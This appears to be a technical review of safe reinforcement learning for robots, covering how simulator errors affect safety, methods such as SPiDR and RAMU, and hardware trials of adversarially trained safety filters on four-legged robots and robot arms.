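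In simulation a policy can read the robot's speed directly, but a real robot usually has to estimate it. An accelerometer that reads 0.05 m/s² too high, for example, produces a speed error of 0.5 m/s after ten seconds if nothing corrects it. Noisy estimates of the obstacles' speed sharply reduced the success rate in Liu and colleagues' tests.

Simulated cameras often leave out lens flare and the distortion caused by fast movement. Real depth sensors can miss shiny or transparent surfaces, so a robot may not detect a glass door. Aljalbout and colleagues also point out that real sensor noise depends on the scene and persists over time, whereas many simulators add independent random errors. A policy can average out independent errors over a few readings, but not an error that persists across all of them, such as a missing door.

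Engineers sometimes leave out part of the physics on purpose because a simpler model runs faster. In one study, As and colleagues trained a simulated race car with a model that ignored the forces between tyres and road, then tested it in a simulator that included them. Controllers from ordinary training and from training with varied parameters both broke the safety limit. The Go1's backflip failed for a similar reason.

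Training can make all of these errors worse because it selects the behaviour with the highest simulated score. Suppose 1,000 gaits are equally good in reality, but their simulated scores are each off by a random amount, typically 5 points up or down. The errors average out to zero across all the gaits, but the one with the highest score will look about 16 points better than it is, because selecting the highest score also selects for a large error. A flaw in the scoring has the same effect. *Physical AI* gives the example of a part that reaches the right depth in simulation, and so counts as correctly inserted, but would not hold in a real fixture.

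### Why safety suffers more than reward

A policy trained to maximize reward within a safety limit usually ends up close to the limit, because staying further from it often means less reward. This is clear in Rabiei and colleagues' drone task, where the goal lies exactly on the boundary of the safe region. A small tracking error there barely reduces the reward but can take the drone over the boundary.

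*Transferable Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Latent Embeddings and Dynamic Policy Adaptation* (Han and Feng, 2026) measured both effects on PointGoal2, the harder of the Safety Gym navigation tasks described earlier. The study trained an ordinary constrained policy in one simulated environment and tested it in 64 others with different physics. The policy's reward fell only from 93.0 to 91.4, but its safety cost rose from 9.7 to 29.6, above the limit of 10, so checking the reward alone would have missed the safety failure.

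In Han and Feng's simulated driving task, however, the same kind of policy lost 40% of its reward while its cost rose by 61%. PointGoal2 may exaggerate the contrast between reward and cost because driving through a hazard does not directly reduce the reward.

The rate of rare failures is especially sensitive to small simulator errors. Suppose a robot's clearance from a wall follows a bell curve with an average of 15 cm and a standard deviation of 5 cm. The robot touches the wall in about 0.13% of passes. If a simulator error moves the real robot 5 cm closer on average, it touches the wall in 2.3% of passes, about 17 times as often, even though its speed and route are almost the same. Rabiei and colleagues point out that compliance with a limit on average cost tends to degrade gradually as the model gets worse, but compliance with a requirement never to leave the safe region does not necessarily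 do so.

### Training in many simulators at once

The usual remedy is domain randomization. Before each simulated run, the software draws physical parameters such as mass, friction and motor strength from chosen ranges. The policy then has to cope with all of them, in the hope that the real machine is somewhere in the range. In safe reinforcement learning, the problem becomes

maximise the average reward over simulators, subject to the average cost over simulators ≤ d

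Domain randomization, which trains a policy across varied simulators, takes little extra effort, and As and colleagues call it the de facto tool for moving policies to real machines. But a policy can meet its safety budget on average and still exceed it in some simulators. If a policy has a safety cost of 10 in nine simulators and 100 in the tenth, its average is 19, below a budget of 25. If the real machine resembles the tenth simulator, the cost will be about four times the budget.

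Even a controller that meets its cost limit in every simulator, not just on average, can break it on the real machine. As and colleagues construct a case with two actions, each of which leads by chance either to a state that earns both reward and cost forever or to one that earns neither. Suppose that in every simulator the first action leads to the costly state with probability 55% and the second with 50%, while the true figures are 60% and 55%. If the limit is 55%, training picks the first action, which earns more reward and just meets the limit in simulation but exceeds it on the real machine. The same can happen however accurate the simulators are, unless they are perfect. The amount by which the controller exceeds the limit shrinks with the simulators' error, so the case disproves a guarantee but does not suggest that good simulators lead to large violations.

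Choosing which parameters to vary matters a great deal. In *Risk-Averse Model Uncertainty for Distributionally Robust Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Queeney and Benosman (2023) trained policies on five simulated tasks and tested them under changed physics. Their own method, RAMU (risk-averse model uncertainty), needs only one simulator. For each recorded step, it creates five versions of the next state by stretching or shrinking the change in each variable by up to 20%. It estimates the future cost of each version, sorts the five estimates and takes a weighted average in which the worst counts for about 46% and the best for 6%. With estimates of 10, 8, 6, 4 and 2, the plain average is 6 and RAMU's is 7.9.

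| Training method | Policies within the safety limit | Reward (standard = 1) | Cost (standard = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard safe reinforcement learning | 51% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Domain randomization, same parameter as in the test | 76% | 1.14 | 0.72 |
| Domain randomization, a different parameter | 55% | 1.02 | 1.02 |
| RAMU | 80% | 1.08 | 0.51 |
| Adversarial training | 82% | 1.05 | 0.48 |

Randomizing the wrong parameter was hardly better than not randomizing. The 76% result is somewhat inflated because that version trained on some of the test conditions. RAMU and adversarial training (which uses disturbances to represent model errors) did slightly better, and neither required knowing which parameter would change.

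Queeney and Benosman prove that RAMU protects against the worst reweighting of the next states it generates, within limits set by the weights. The designer chooses how those states vary, so the guarantee depends on how good that choice is.

### Adding the simulator's error to the cost

As and colleagues presented SPiDR at the NeurIPS conference in 2025. The name stands for "sim-to-real via pessimistic domain randomization", and the method starts from a bound on the real cost:

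C_real ≤ C_sim + γL/(1 − γ) × D

C_sim is the average cost over the simulators. γ is the discount factor, which makes each later step count for less. D is the mismatch between the next state in simulation and in reality, measured as a distance and averaged over the situations the policy encounters in simulation. When outcomes are random, this is the distance between two probability distributions. L is the Lipschitz constant of the future cost, which limits how much that cost can change per unit change in the state.

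With a discount of 0.99, a Lipschitz constant of 1 and a mismatch of 0.01, the second term is (0.99 × 1 / 0.01) × 0.01 = 0.99. A simulated cost of 0.5 then guarantees only that the real cost is at most 1.49, which is not enough to certify a budget of 1. That would require either a mismatch of about 0.005 or a simulated cost of at most 0.01. The second term is much larger than the mismatch because the simulator can be wrong at every step, and with this discount the future steps have a combined weight of 99.

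A Lipschitz constant of 1 is optimistic for a robot that can fall. Suppose a 1 cm difference in position decides whether the robot stays up or falls and lies on the floor for the rest of the run, incurring a cost of 1 per step. The future cost can then jump by up to 100 over 1 cm, so L is about 10,000 per metre, and a mismatch of a tenth of a millimetre adds 99 to the bound. Since the total discounted cost cannot exceed 100, the bound barely limits it. The bound is most useful for costs that change gradually, such as the time a joint spends near its limit.

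Nobody can calculate the mismatch without already knowing how the real machine behaves. SPiDR uses the disagreement between simulators as a substitute:

1. One simulator, with randomly drawn parameters, moves the robot forward by one step.
2. Several others with different parameters start from the same state, apply the same command and predict the next state.
3. The algorithm calculates the variance of the predictions for each state variable and adds the variances together.
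4. It multiplies the sum by a weight λ and adds the result to the cost of that step.

If three simulators predict speeds of 1.9, 2.0 and 2.1 m/s and agree on everything else, the variance is 0.0067. With λ = 45, a value that worked on the race car, the cost of the step rises by 0.3. If all three predict the same speed, the cost does not change. Any standard algorithm for constrained problems can then train the policy on the new cost. In simulation, eight predictions per step were enough to keep the cost within budget on the three tasks that As and colleagues checked, and 32 slowed training only slightly.

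The main theorem covers an ideal version of SPiDR. If the penalty in each state equals γL/(1 − γ) times the worst mismatch of any simulator there, a policy that meets the budget in simulation also meets it on the real machine. This follows from the bound, because the penalised simulated cost is never lower than the real cost. The theorem assumes that some policy can meet the stricter budget, which may be impossible if the simulators are poor. A second theorem, in the appendix, connects the ideal penalty to the disagreement SPiDR actually uses, but its conditions are much harder to meet.

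### Tests on a race car and a walking robot

As and colleagues tested each race car policy in five real trials and each Unitree Go1 policy in ten. The small remote-controlled car had to reach a goal without leaving its area or hitting obstacles, and harder impacts incurred a higher cost. For the Go1, a step had a cost of 1 if any joint entered the outer part of its range, where the legs may collide with each other.

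SPiDR kept the average cost within budget on both machines. Domain randomization met the budget in simulation but greatly exceeded it on both real machines. On the car, it also earned less reward than SPiDR because it often overshot the goal, while SPiDR's slower policies did not. On the Go1, both methods lost a similar amount of reward when moved from simulation to the real robot. When the researchers repeated the Go1 experiment using PPO for training, SPiDR again met the budget on the real robot, while domain randomization met it only in simulation.

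The Go1 robot followed the commands in about 12% of trials with RAMU and fell in the rest, whereas with SPiDR it completed every trial without a fall. But RAMU ran with its default settings and trained in a single simulator, which As and colleagues think is the main reason it failed. They suggest it might transfer better if combined with domain randomization, so the test is weak evidence against its way of weighting costs.

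The Go1 result is also narrower than "safe walking" because the measured cost counts joints near their limits, not falls. As and colleagues chose this cost partly because a robot can measure its joint angles accurately without estimating anything. This makes the measurement trustworthy but leaves out the problem of state estimation.

The choice of λ makes "zero-shot" slightly misleading too. As and colleagues recommend starting on the real machine with a large λ and lowering it until the measured cost is close to the budget. They argue that the first policy is safe if λ starts high enough, so the later trials only improve performance. That is reasonable, but it requires knowing in advance how high λ must start. The final policy also benefited from real trials that plain domain randomization did not need.

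A simpler alternative is to train with a smaller budget and hope the difference covers the simulator's errors. On the race car, this failed even with a training budget of zero, because the algorithm could not find a policy that met it. SPiDR has the advantage of being cautious mainly where the simulators disagree.

### When all the simulators are wrong in the same way

Disagreement between simulators can reveal only errors that differ between them. Suppose a car drives at 10 m/s and its brakes can slow it by 5 m/s². The simulators use slightly different values for its mass and air resistance, but all omit a 0.2-second delay in the brakes. They predict that if the car brakes 11 m from a wall, it will stop about a metre short. The real car travels 2 m before the brakes act and hits the wall at about 3 m/s. Because the simulators' predictions were almost identical, SPiDR would have added almost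 no penalty.

The theorem in the appendix allows for this error but does not remove it. With high probability, it limits the worst mismatch to

C₁v + C₂ε + √(C₃/n) + C₄/n

where v is the disagreement, n is the number of simulators and ε limits how far reality, or any one simulator, can be from the average of all the simulators. More simulators shrink the last two terms, but C₂ε stays. The theorem also assumes that the predictions always differ by some minimum amount, and its measure of distance becomes infinite if reality produces a next state that the simulators consider impossible. A missing brake delay can violate both assumptions. The constants depend on the number of possible states as well, which is infinite for a robot with continuous joint angles.

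SPiDR also has trouble with the two-action example that As and colleagues use against domain randomization, because its penalty would not identify the more dangerous action. All the simulators in the example are identical, so the only variance comes from chance, and it is 0.2475 for the action that breaks the limit and 0.25 for the safer one. The penalty would still make training more cautious overall.

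Yet SPiDR did well in the simulated race car test, where every training simulator lacked tyre forces. It was the only one of the four methods that met the limit. RAMU failed to, as did domain randomization, even when the range of throttle strengths was widened from 0.4–0.6 to 0.1–0.9. SPiDR probably succeeded because the simulators' predictions differ most for fast, forceful driving, where tyre forces also matter most. The penalty slowed the car down and so happened to protect it from an effect that no training simulator included. If the missing effect had been a problem at low speed, there would be no reason to expect the same protection.

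SPiDR did well but not perfectly in later simulated tests by Han and Feng, who were comparing it with a method of their own. In PointGoal2, its cost was 11.2 against a budget of 10. Domain randomization's cost was 35.9, worse than that of the policy trained in a single environment. In the driving task, SPiDR met the budget of 20 with a cost of 18.5, but its reward dropped from 441 to 280.

### Other remedies

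Real data can expose an error that all the simulators share. Engineers can use it to measure parameters such as friction and delay, or train a network to predict the difference between simulated and real motion and add that to the simulator. In one of several examples that Aljalbout and colleagues describe, a network supplied the aerodynamic forces missing from a model of a fast drone. But the correction depends on the quality of its data, and recordings of careful flights contain little information about the moments just before a crash, which matter most for safety.

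*Sim-to-Lab-to-Real* (Hsu, Ren and colleagues, 2022) adds a training stage between the simulator and the real world. The policy first learns in an ordinary simulator, then in a more realistic "Lab" setting, which As and colleagues describe as a high-fidelity simulator. During the Lab stage, a learned safety filter guards against collisions. The method uses a statistical theorem to set a lower limit of 70–90% on expected performance and safety in new environments. Such theorems require the new environments to be of the same kind as those in the Lab stage, and a limit of 70% still allows failure in three environments out of ten. The researchers tested the method on a four-legged robot three times in each of ten real indoor spaces.

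Training on a deliberately simplified model can also come with a guarantee, if a second controller handles the missing part. For their drone, Rabiei and colleagues prove that the probability of staying safe for a whole run is at least

1 − δ − L(e₀ + βD) / (1 − α)

Here δ is the allowed failure probability on the simplified model, e₀ is the initial error in the drone's tilt, and D is the total amount the requested tilt changes during the run. The second controller leaves a fraction α of its error uncorrected at each step, and β measures how much a changing request adds to that error. L now measures how strongly a tilt error affects the drone's movement.

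If δ is 0.025, L is 0.1, α and β are both 0.5, and the initial error is zero, a total change of 1 gives a guarantee of 87.5%. A total change of 10 makes the limit negative, so it guarantees nothing, and this can easily happen on long or jerky flights. But an engineer can measure how well the second controller follows its commands, while no one can measure most of the quantities in SPiDR's theorems. The proof also assumes that the simplified model would be exactly right if the tilt were exactly right, and wind would break that assumption.

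Han and Feng let the policy adapt after deployment. A network summarises the machine's recent behaviour in a short vector, which the policy uses to adjust its actions. The policy initially gives extra weight to the worst predicted costs, then becomes less cautious as it gathers data. In the PointGoal2 tests, this method had a cost of 8.9 and was the only one of the five to stay within budget. Without the cautious start, the cost exceeded the budget until the policy had gathered enough data.

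Han and Feng's safety theorem applies only after the machine has collected a certain amount of data, so it does not cover the first moments of use. It also requires the real environment to fall within the range of the training simulators, so it would not cover a brake delay that none of the simulators includes. Finally, the environment must stay fixed, and they leave sudden changes, such as a dry road turning icy, to future work.

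## What have robot trials of adversarially trained controllers shown?

Adversarial training depends heavily on its simulator, because the opponent learns to exploit whatever physics the simulator contains, realistic or not. Trials on real machines are the main check on whether the resulting safety carries over to hardware. Five studies from 2024 to 2026 report such trials, all on four-legged robots. Four tested adversarially trained controllers, and one tested a filter built on the same worst-case game. The results are mostly encouraging, but the comparisons typically use ten trials per condition, and two studies give no trial count.

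### Pulling a walking robot with a rope

Nguyen and colleagues tested their gameplay filter on two commercial robots, the Ghost Robotics Spirit S40 and the Unitree Go2. In each run, the robot walked to a goal using a simple hand-written gait while a person tugged on a rope tied to its trunk. A force gauge on the rope measured the pull 1,000 times a second and gave an alert at 50 newtons (roughly the weight of 5 kg), the largest force the simulated opponent could use in training. A run failed if any part of the robot except its feet touched the ground.

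The table gives the results for the S40. The critic filter uses only the trained critic's estimate and does not simulate a match. "Near the bound" includes tugs up to about 55 N.

| Controller | Safe runs under tugging | All tugs withstood | Tugs within or near the bound withstood | Safe runs on irregular terrain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gameplay filter | 7 of 10 | 53 of 56 | 33 of 35 | 10 of 10 |
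| Critic filter | 4 of 10 | 22 of 28 | 10 of 15 | 5 of 10 |
| No filter | 0 of 10 | 6 of 16 | 1 of 5 | 5 of 10 |

Counting runs understates the gameplay filter's advantage. A run ends when the robot falls, so a robot that stays up longer has to withstand more tugs. The robot fell on about 5% of tugs with the gameplay filter, 21% with the critic filter and 63% with no filter.

All three failed runs with the gameplay filter had peak forces above the 50 N bound, the lowest being 52.7 N, which is consistent with the aim of keeping the robot safe within that bound. With the critic filter, one failed run peaked at 40 N. The robot took about 26 seconds to reach the goal with either filter, so the extra protection added little time.

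Nguyen and colleagues warn against treating the numbers as a precise comparison, because they could not reproduce identical conditions for each controller. In the safe runs, for example, the average peak force was 74 N with the critic filter and 68 N with the gameplay filter.

On the Go2, the robot was safe in 8 of 10 runs with the gameplay filter, 7 of 10 with the maker's walking controller and 0 of 10 with the hand-written gait alone. Five runs with the filter and five with the maker's controller stayed within the 50 N bound, and the robot was safe in all ten. The two therefore differed by only one run, at higher forces. The hand-written gait alone failed in one run where the force peaked at 15 N. The filter made a very fragile gait about as sturdy as a commercial controller, which is an achievement, but the trials give a Go2 owner little reason to replace the controller that came with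 the robot.

The Go2 trials support the claim that the method works on more than one machine. Nguyen and colleagues kept the training settings from the S40, switched to the Go2's simulator model and added its foot-contact readings.

### How much does peak force tell us?

With the gameplay filter, the Go2 withstood tugs that peaked at 215 N in one run but fell in another where they peaked at 104 N. Peak force is therefore a poor measure of how hard a tug is to resist, which also depends on the tug's direction and duration and the robot's posture at the time.

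The MAGICS trial is hard to interpret. Wang and colleagues trained two controllers for the Go2 robot with a 50 N force bound, one using MAGICS and the other using the older ISAACS method, and ran each in a filter that relied on its critic. A person then tugged the robot from different angles. The robot stayed up for the full 25 seconds with MAGICS, under peaks above 120 N, but fell under a smaller peak with ISAACS. The paper doesn't report the number of trials and plots the forces from one test of each controller.

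The trial shows that a MAGICS controller can withstand more than twice its training force on a real robot. It is weak evidence that MAGICS beats ISAACS, since the two robots did not face the same tugs. Withstanding 120 N is also unremarkable for this machine, because the maker's controller survived a run that peaked at 135 N in the trials by Nguyen and colleagues.

A separate test on the S40 gives clearer evidence for adversarial training itself. Nguyen and colleagues ran several controllers without a filter and measured the largest pull each could withstand from four directions. The controller trained against an opponent withstood 101 to 150 N, depending on the direction. One trained for the same goal but with random forces withstood only 43 to 72 N, so from some directions it could not handle even the forces it had trained with. Some of these maximums may be too low, because it is difficult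 to pull harder on a robot that steps towards the person pulling it.

In the same test, a fixed crouching stance with no learning withstood 140 to 174 N. The learned controller's main contribution is therefore to get a moving robot into a stable stance, which the fixed stance cannot do. The controllers trained with ordinary safety rewards, and one trained adversarially without a target set, overreacted and flipped the robot over before anyone pulled the rope.

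A person with a rope is also a much weaker attacker than the simulated opponent. The person could only pull, and from a single attachment point, while the simulated opponent could push or pull anywhere on the trunk and change the force at every step. The rope trials are therefore probably better evidence about ordinary disturbances than about the targeted attacks that defeated the gameplay filter in almost every simulated run.

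### Ground that the simulator left out

Nguyen and colleagues used a simulator that contained only flat ground. In the terrain test, the S40 had to cross a 2 by 4 metre area with a 15-degree slope along one edge and two mounds of memory foam, 5 cm and 15 cm high. The filter received no camera images, so it could not detect the terrain in advance. The robot crossed safely every time with the gameplay filter and half the time without it. The critic filter took over slightly more often than the gameplay filter (22% of the time against 19%) but did not reduce falls compared with no filter.

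This is good evidence of safe behaviour outside the modelled conditions. The researchers intended the 50 N force to represent modelling errors as well as actual pushes, and a foot sinking into foam probably disturbs the robot in a similar way. A staircase or a ledge might disturb it differently, and the filter would still simulate flat ground. Successful crossings also took longer with the gameplay filter, averaging 41 seconds compared with 16 seconds with no filter.

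Lin, Peng and Bansal (2024), in *One Filter to Deploy Them All*, tested a filter that prevents collisions rather than falls. It models a Unitree Go1 as a simple car with three state variables, two for position and one for heading. With so few variables, a computer can solve the safety game on a grid, so this method needs no learned opponent. The researchers solved the game for 1,000 random arrangements of obstacles, then trained a network to predict the solution from a laser (LiDAR) scan. As the robot walks, the filter compares the robot's recent movement with the car model's prediction. If the two disagree, for instance because the robot is slipping, the filter raises its disturbance bound and becomes more cautious.

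The Go1 had to get through a maze of walls and round obstacles. Lin and colleagues paired the filter with five controllers and ran ten trials of each on a normal floor. They then repeated the trials with an oil-soaked tarp just before the first obstacle.

| | Collisions, normal floor | Collisions, oily floor |
|---|---|---|
| All five controllers, no filter | 31 of 50 | 48 of 50 |
| All five controllers, with the filter | 1 of 50 | 9 of 50 |
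| One agile controller, with its own safety system | 1 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| The same agile controller, with the new filter | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 |

The first row exaggerates the benefit because two of the five controllers used a planner that heads straight for the goal without trying to avoid anything. Those two account for 20 of the 31 collisions on the normal floor. The comparison in the last two rows is stronger evidence. The agile controller comes from an earlier system, Agile But Safe, which has its own learned safety switch. That switch worked about as well as the new filter on the normal floor, but not as well on the slippery one.

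Even with the new filter, the robot hit something in 18% of the oily trials. Lin and colleagues explain that the real disturbance can exceed the filter's estimate, which takes time to adjust. The estimate is based on the last few seconds of movement, and a robot walking at 1 m/s can cross a metre of oil before most of that data comes from the oily surface.

The researchers also filmed the robot recovering from a kick on a slippery floor, avoiding a box that someone suddenly placed in its path, and resisting a person who tried to steer it into a pillar. They give no trial counts for these demonstrations. To get good performance in tight indoor spaces, they had to remove the extra 49 cm safety margin that the filter normally keeps to allow for errors in the network, and ignore laser readings outside a 90-degree cone in front of the robot. These changes left the filter with less protection against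 its own errors where obstacles were closest.

### Playing against a person

Wu and colleagues tested a more active disturbance, a human opponent. A Go2 played the attacker-and-defender version of their game against the human, with the same rules against falls, collisions and leaving the field. The attacker has to reach a target line before time runs out. Each of five training methods was tested in ten trials per role, for a total of 100 trials. One method trained the policy with a safety filter and kept the filter during the trials. The other four were conventional and had no filter.

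| Training method | Attacking: scored | Attacking: safe | Defending: stopped the human | Defending: safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the safety filter | 7 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Ending each training run at a violation | 5 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| Fixed penalty for violations | 3 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| CPO | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
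| Automatically adjusted penalty | 2 of 10 | 2 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 6 of 10 |

CPO's perfect safety record in defence is misleading because the robot avoided violations by crossing the field passively and never stopped the human from scoring.

The filtered policy was safe in 17 of 20 robot trials, or 85%, close to its 88% in simulation. The two penalty methods fell from just under 70% in simulation to 40% in the robot trials. This suggests that the filtered policy's safety carried over better, although the opponents in simulation were other robots. The filtered policy was safe in only three more of the 20 trials than the best conventional method.

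The trials also can't separate the effect of the filter from the effect of training with it because, unlike the simulated games, they did not include conventional policies with the filter added afterwards. Part of the filtered policy's lead may come simply from having a filter.

Testing against a human is harder in one way and easier in another than testing against the trained adversary. It is harder because the policy had practised against simulated four-legged robots and, according to Wu and colleagues, had not met the human's strategies in training. It is easier because the filter's adversary learned to force the robot into a violation, while the human was trying to win a game by running around the robot and had no reason to look for the movement most likely to topple it.

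The human also played differently against each method. When defending, the human reached an average peak speed of 2.1 m/s against the filtered policy and 0.7 m/s against the policy with an adjusted penalty. Wu and colleagues think this shows that the filtered policy faced tougher opposition. They may be right, but the human also has less time to speed up when a trial ends early because the robot falls.

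For robots that work near people, the tracking system matters as much as the scores. The human and the robot both wore trackers, which two base stations at the corners of the field located, so the robot never had to detect a person with its own sensors. Under the collision rule, contact that the human started did not count against the robot. This is reasonable in a sport, but a person can be injured no matter who starts the collision.

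### One jump across a gap

In *Winning a Won Game*, Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) gave a robot the task of jumping a 25 cm gap, landing safely and staying upright on the far side. They call this kind of requirement strict reach-avoid-stay, meaning the robot must reach a target without failing on the way and then never leave it. Under an ordinary reach-avoid filter, the task is complete when the robot first reaches the target, even if it is about to tumble.

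The filter combines two learned values. One estimates whether the robot can remain safely in the target indefinitely, and the other estimates whether it can reach a state where that is possible. The task policy only walks towards the far side, so the filter has to turn the walk into a run-up, a crouch and a jump.

In simulation, an adversary pushed the robot with up to 30 N, and each filter had 1,000 attempts. The new filter succeeded in 86.9% of attempts and an ordinary reach-avoid filter in 63.3%. A filter designed only to avoid failure succeeded in 0.7%, because it usually kept the robot from completing the jump. These results strongly support including the landing in the definition of safety.

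Oh and colleagues report one successful jump on hardware, shown in a series of photographs. They don't say how many attempts they made, and they did not run the other filters on the real robot. The result shows that the jump is physically possible and that the policy can transfer to a real Go2. It is almost no evidence of reliability, because a robot that made the jump only half the time would have a 75% chance of at least one success in two attempts. The paper also states that its guarantees do not automatically extend to the learned values, so they can't make up for the missing trials.

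Oh and colleagues also tried the filter on a small race car. With the new filter, the car finished 98% of 1,000 simulated races without a collision and overtook far more often than with the other filters.

### The same few people and robots

All four studies of adversarially trained controllers share an author, Duy Nguyen, and three of them ran their robot trials only on the Go2. The fifth study, by Lin, Peng and Bansal, is separate work but addresses a different problem with a different method. None of the five repeats another group's trial under the same conditions. One group's mistake in setting up its robots, or its unusual skill at tuning them, could therefore affect most of this evidence.

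People applied the disturbances by hand, and none of the papers describes keeping them from knowing which controller was running. A tester who expects one controller to do well may unintentionally pull slightly more gently, or pull slightly harder to show it off. A motorised rope that applied the same sequence of forces to every controller would remove this problem. It could also test whether the attacks that defeat a filter in simulation work on the real robot.

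The trials were also short. The S40's successful runs with the gameplay filter, under tugging and on the irregular terrain, total about ten minutes of walking. That is too little time for joints to wear or for rare combinations of events to occur.

The researchers also chose what counted as a failure, and in the rope trials only a fall did. The gameplay filter sometimes kept the S40 upright by making it spring into a wide stance. If a leg had hit a bystander, the run would still have counted as safe.

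## What happens when robots learn skills or safe behaviour on real hardware?

The robots in the rope, maze and game trials ran finished controllers. When a robot learns on real hardware, its early mistakes happen there too, and each one can damage something or require a person to spend several minutes resetting. In two of the five studies below, the robot learns with skills. The other three only make trial and error less dangerous, so they are evidence about safe exploration but not about skill-based safety.

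### Handing control to a recovery policy

Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues (2020), in *Recovery RL*, paired a task policy, which pursues reward and ignores safety, with a learned fallback called the recovery policy. A network called the safety critic decides which of them acts by estimating

Q(s, a) = c + (1 − c) γ E[Q(s′, a′)]

where c is 1 during a violation and 0 otherwise, s′ and a′ are the next state and action, and γ is the discount factor. If γ is 0.8 and a collision is certain in five steps, Q is 0.8⁵, or about 0.33. With a threshold of 0.3, the recovery policy would take over at that point and no sooner.

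The critic needs examples of dangerous situations before it can detect danger. For the physical test, the researchers therefore started the robot in various places and drove it towards the nearest obstacle, then trained the critic and the recovery policy on the recordings. In a simulated task of pulling a block out of a group, the method did much worse without this kind of pretraining. The method also needed a small change to the training data, so that when the recovery policy overrides an action, the task policy learns as if its own proposed action had led to the outcome. Without this change, the task policy rarely completed the task.

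Thananjeyan and colleagues tested their method on a da Vinci Research Kit, a delicate, cable-driven surgical robot. Using images from an overhead camera, the robot had to bring the tip of its arm within 2 mm of a target without touching 3D-printed obstacles. They compared their method with two alternatives, one that ignored safety and one with an automatically adjusted penalty, and trained each of the three methods three times. Their method's ratio of successes to violations was about three times that of the better alternative.

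That ratio can give the same score to robots with very different safety records. The researchers added 1 to both counts to avoid dividing by zero, so a robot with 2 successes and no violations scores 3, and so does a robot with 20 successes and 6 violations. A more informative result is that in most of their tasks, the recovery policy was usually already in control when a violation happened. In those cases, the critic had detected the danger, but the recovery policy could not avoid it.

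Six years later, *SEVI* used the same arrangement with a different critic. A critic trained on few failures can make confident but wrong predictions in unfamiliar situations, so this one also estimates its uncertainty, based on how little data supports each prediction. The recovery policy takes over if either the risk or the uncertainty is too high. It learned from 200 recordings of a person steering the arm away from near-failures.

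In the test, a Franka Research 3 robot arm had to pick up a USB plug and insert it into a slot without pressing too hard or entering forbidden areas above a motherboard. The researchers trained each method in three independent three-hour sessions and tested the final policy from each session 50 times.

| Method | Unsafe events per session | Success rate afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| SERL (a system for training on real robots), no safety layer | 56 | 71% |
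| SAC (a standard algorithm), no safety layer | 49 | 61% |
| SAC with a penalty for violations | 37 | 70% |
| Recovery policy with an SQRL-style critic | 35 | 68% |
| SEVI, using risk only | 32 | 66% |
| SEVI, using risk and uncertainty | 15 | 83% |

The paper reports this drop from 35 events to 15 as a 57.1% reduction relative to SQRL, an earlier method. The name is a little misleading, because the original SQRL has no recovery policy and instead rejects risky actions and draws new ones. The version tested here had the same recovery policy as SEVI, so only the critic and the rule for taking over differed, which makes the comparison fairer. Almost all of the improvement came from the uncertainty estimate. The counts varied by only three or four events between sessions, so the difference of 20 is unlikely to be due to chance.

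The arm still had an unsafe event about every 12 minutes. The critic detected 82% of unsafe runs in familiar conditions, but only 57% when the researchers added distracting objects or rearranged the cables. The final tests recorded only whether each attempt succeeded, so the 17% that failed could have been harmless misses or hard impacts.

Adding a second condition for taking over also makes the system more cautious, so a lower risk threshold might have achieved part of the same effect. The researchers varied both thresholds by 20%, but they report only the change in success rate.

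### A teacher built from physics

*Real-DRL* (Mao, Cai and Sha, 2025) replaces the learned recovery policy with a "teacher", a controller computed from the robot's equations of motion. The teacher takes over when the robot has gone part of the way to a safety limit, steers it back and returns control to the learner. The learner also trains on recordings of these corrections, and uses more of them when the robot is close to a limit.

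The robot was a Unitree A1, a commercial four-legged machine. Its forward speed had to stay within 0.6 m/s of the commanded speed and its height within 12 cm of a target. A theorem guarantees that the teacher will keep the robot within these limits and bring it back, as long as the error in the teacher's model stays below a bound. If the estimated error exceeds the bound, the teacher adds a correction to its commands.

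The published settings for the real robot also don't meet the theorem's conditions, so they don't support a guarantee for this robot. The paper gives two values for the point at which the teacher takes over, 60% and 30% of the way to the limit. With the first value, the teacher aims for a point at 18% of the limit and the guarantee covers states up to 48%, so the robot would already be outside the guaranteed region when the teacher took over. With the second value, the robot starts inside the region, but the permitted model error is too large, because a quantity that has to be below 0.49 comes to about 0.77. One of the published numbers may be a misprint.

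After training in simulation, the learner practised on the real A1 for five minutes, split into 20 episodes of 15 seconds. Mao and colleagues switched the teacher off in the first and last episodes and report that the learner could stay safe alone by the last one. In other demonstrations, the full system kept the robot within its limits while people kicked it, pushed it from the side or dropped a load of about 1.8 kg on its back. An earlier method, trained in simulation with varied friction and delays, did not keep the same robot safe.

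These results are plots and videos, with no count of violations or teacher takeovers. They show that the arrangement can work on a real robot, but one successful 15-second episode without the teacher is very little evidence that the learner no longer needs it.

### Learning the skills in simulation first

In *SLAC*, Hu, Stone and Martín-Martín (2025) let a robot make its worst mistakes in a simulator. Only its skills are transferred to the real machine, a Tiago with two arms and a wheeled base. The robot learns these skills without being given a task, in a rough simulation that takes less than 20 minutes to build. Each skill is a list of choices, and training rewards the robot when each choice controls one thing, such as the position of the base or the direction of the camera, and has little effect on the rest.

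The same training adds a safety penalty at every step:

−0.01‖a‖² − 0.1‖a − a_prev‖² − 0.2 × (collision) − 0.05 × (excessive force)

Here a is the current command and a_prev is the previous one. The first two terms penalise large and jerky movements, and the last two apply only when there is a collision or too much force. Together, the terms discourage dangerous skills but do not rule them out.

On the real robot, the network that turns skills into movements stays fixed, and a new policy learns which skill to choose. Each skill lasts 50 steps, or five seconds. The skills respond at every step to the robot's joint positions and its distance from the table or whiteboard, unlike the ten-action blocks in SSkP, Zhang and Guo's skill-planning method. The robot practised each task for 50 minutes, enough time for about 600 skill choices.

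Hu and colleagues compared the method with SERL, which started from scratch, and RLPD, which started with data from a simulation of the task. The table gives unsafe events during training, then successes in ten attempts after training.

| Task | SLAC | SERL | RLPD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wipe a whiteboard | 1 unsafe, 9 successes | 8 unsafe, 0 successes | 34 unsafe, 4 successes |
| Wipe it with an obstacle in the way | 4 unsafe, 8 successes | 22 unsafe, 0 successes | 37 unsafe, 2 successes |
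| Push rubbish into a tray | 0 unsafe, 9 successes | 6 unsafe, 0 successes | 26 unsafe, 3 successes |
| Sweep rubbish into a bag | 0 unsafe, 7 successes | 9 unsafe, 0 successes | 33 unsafe, 0 successes |

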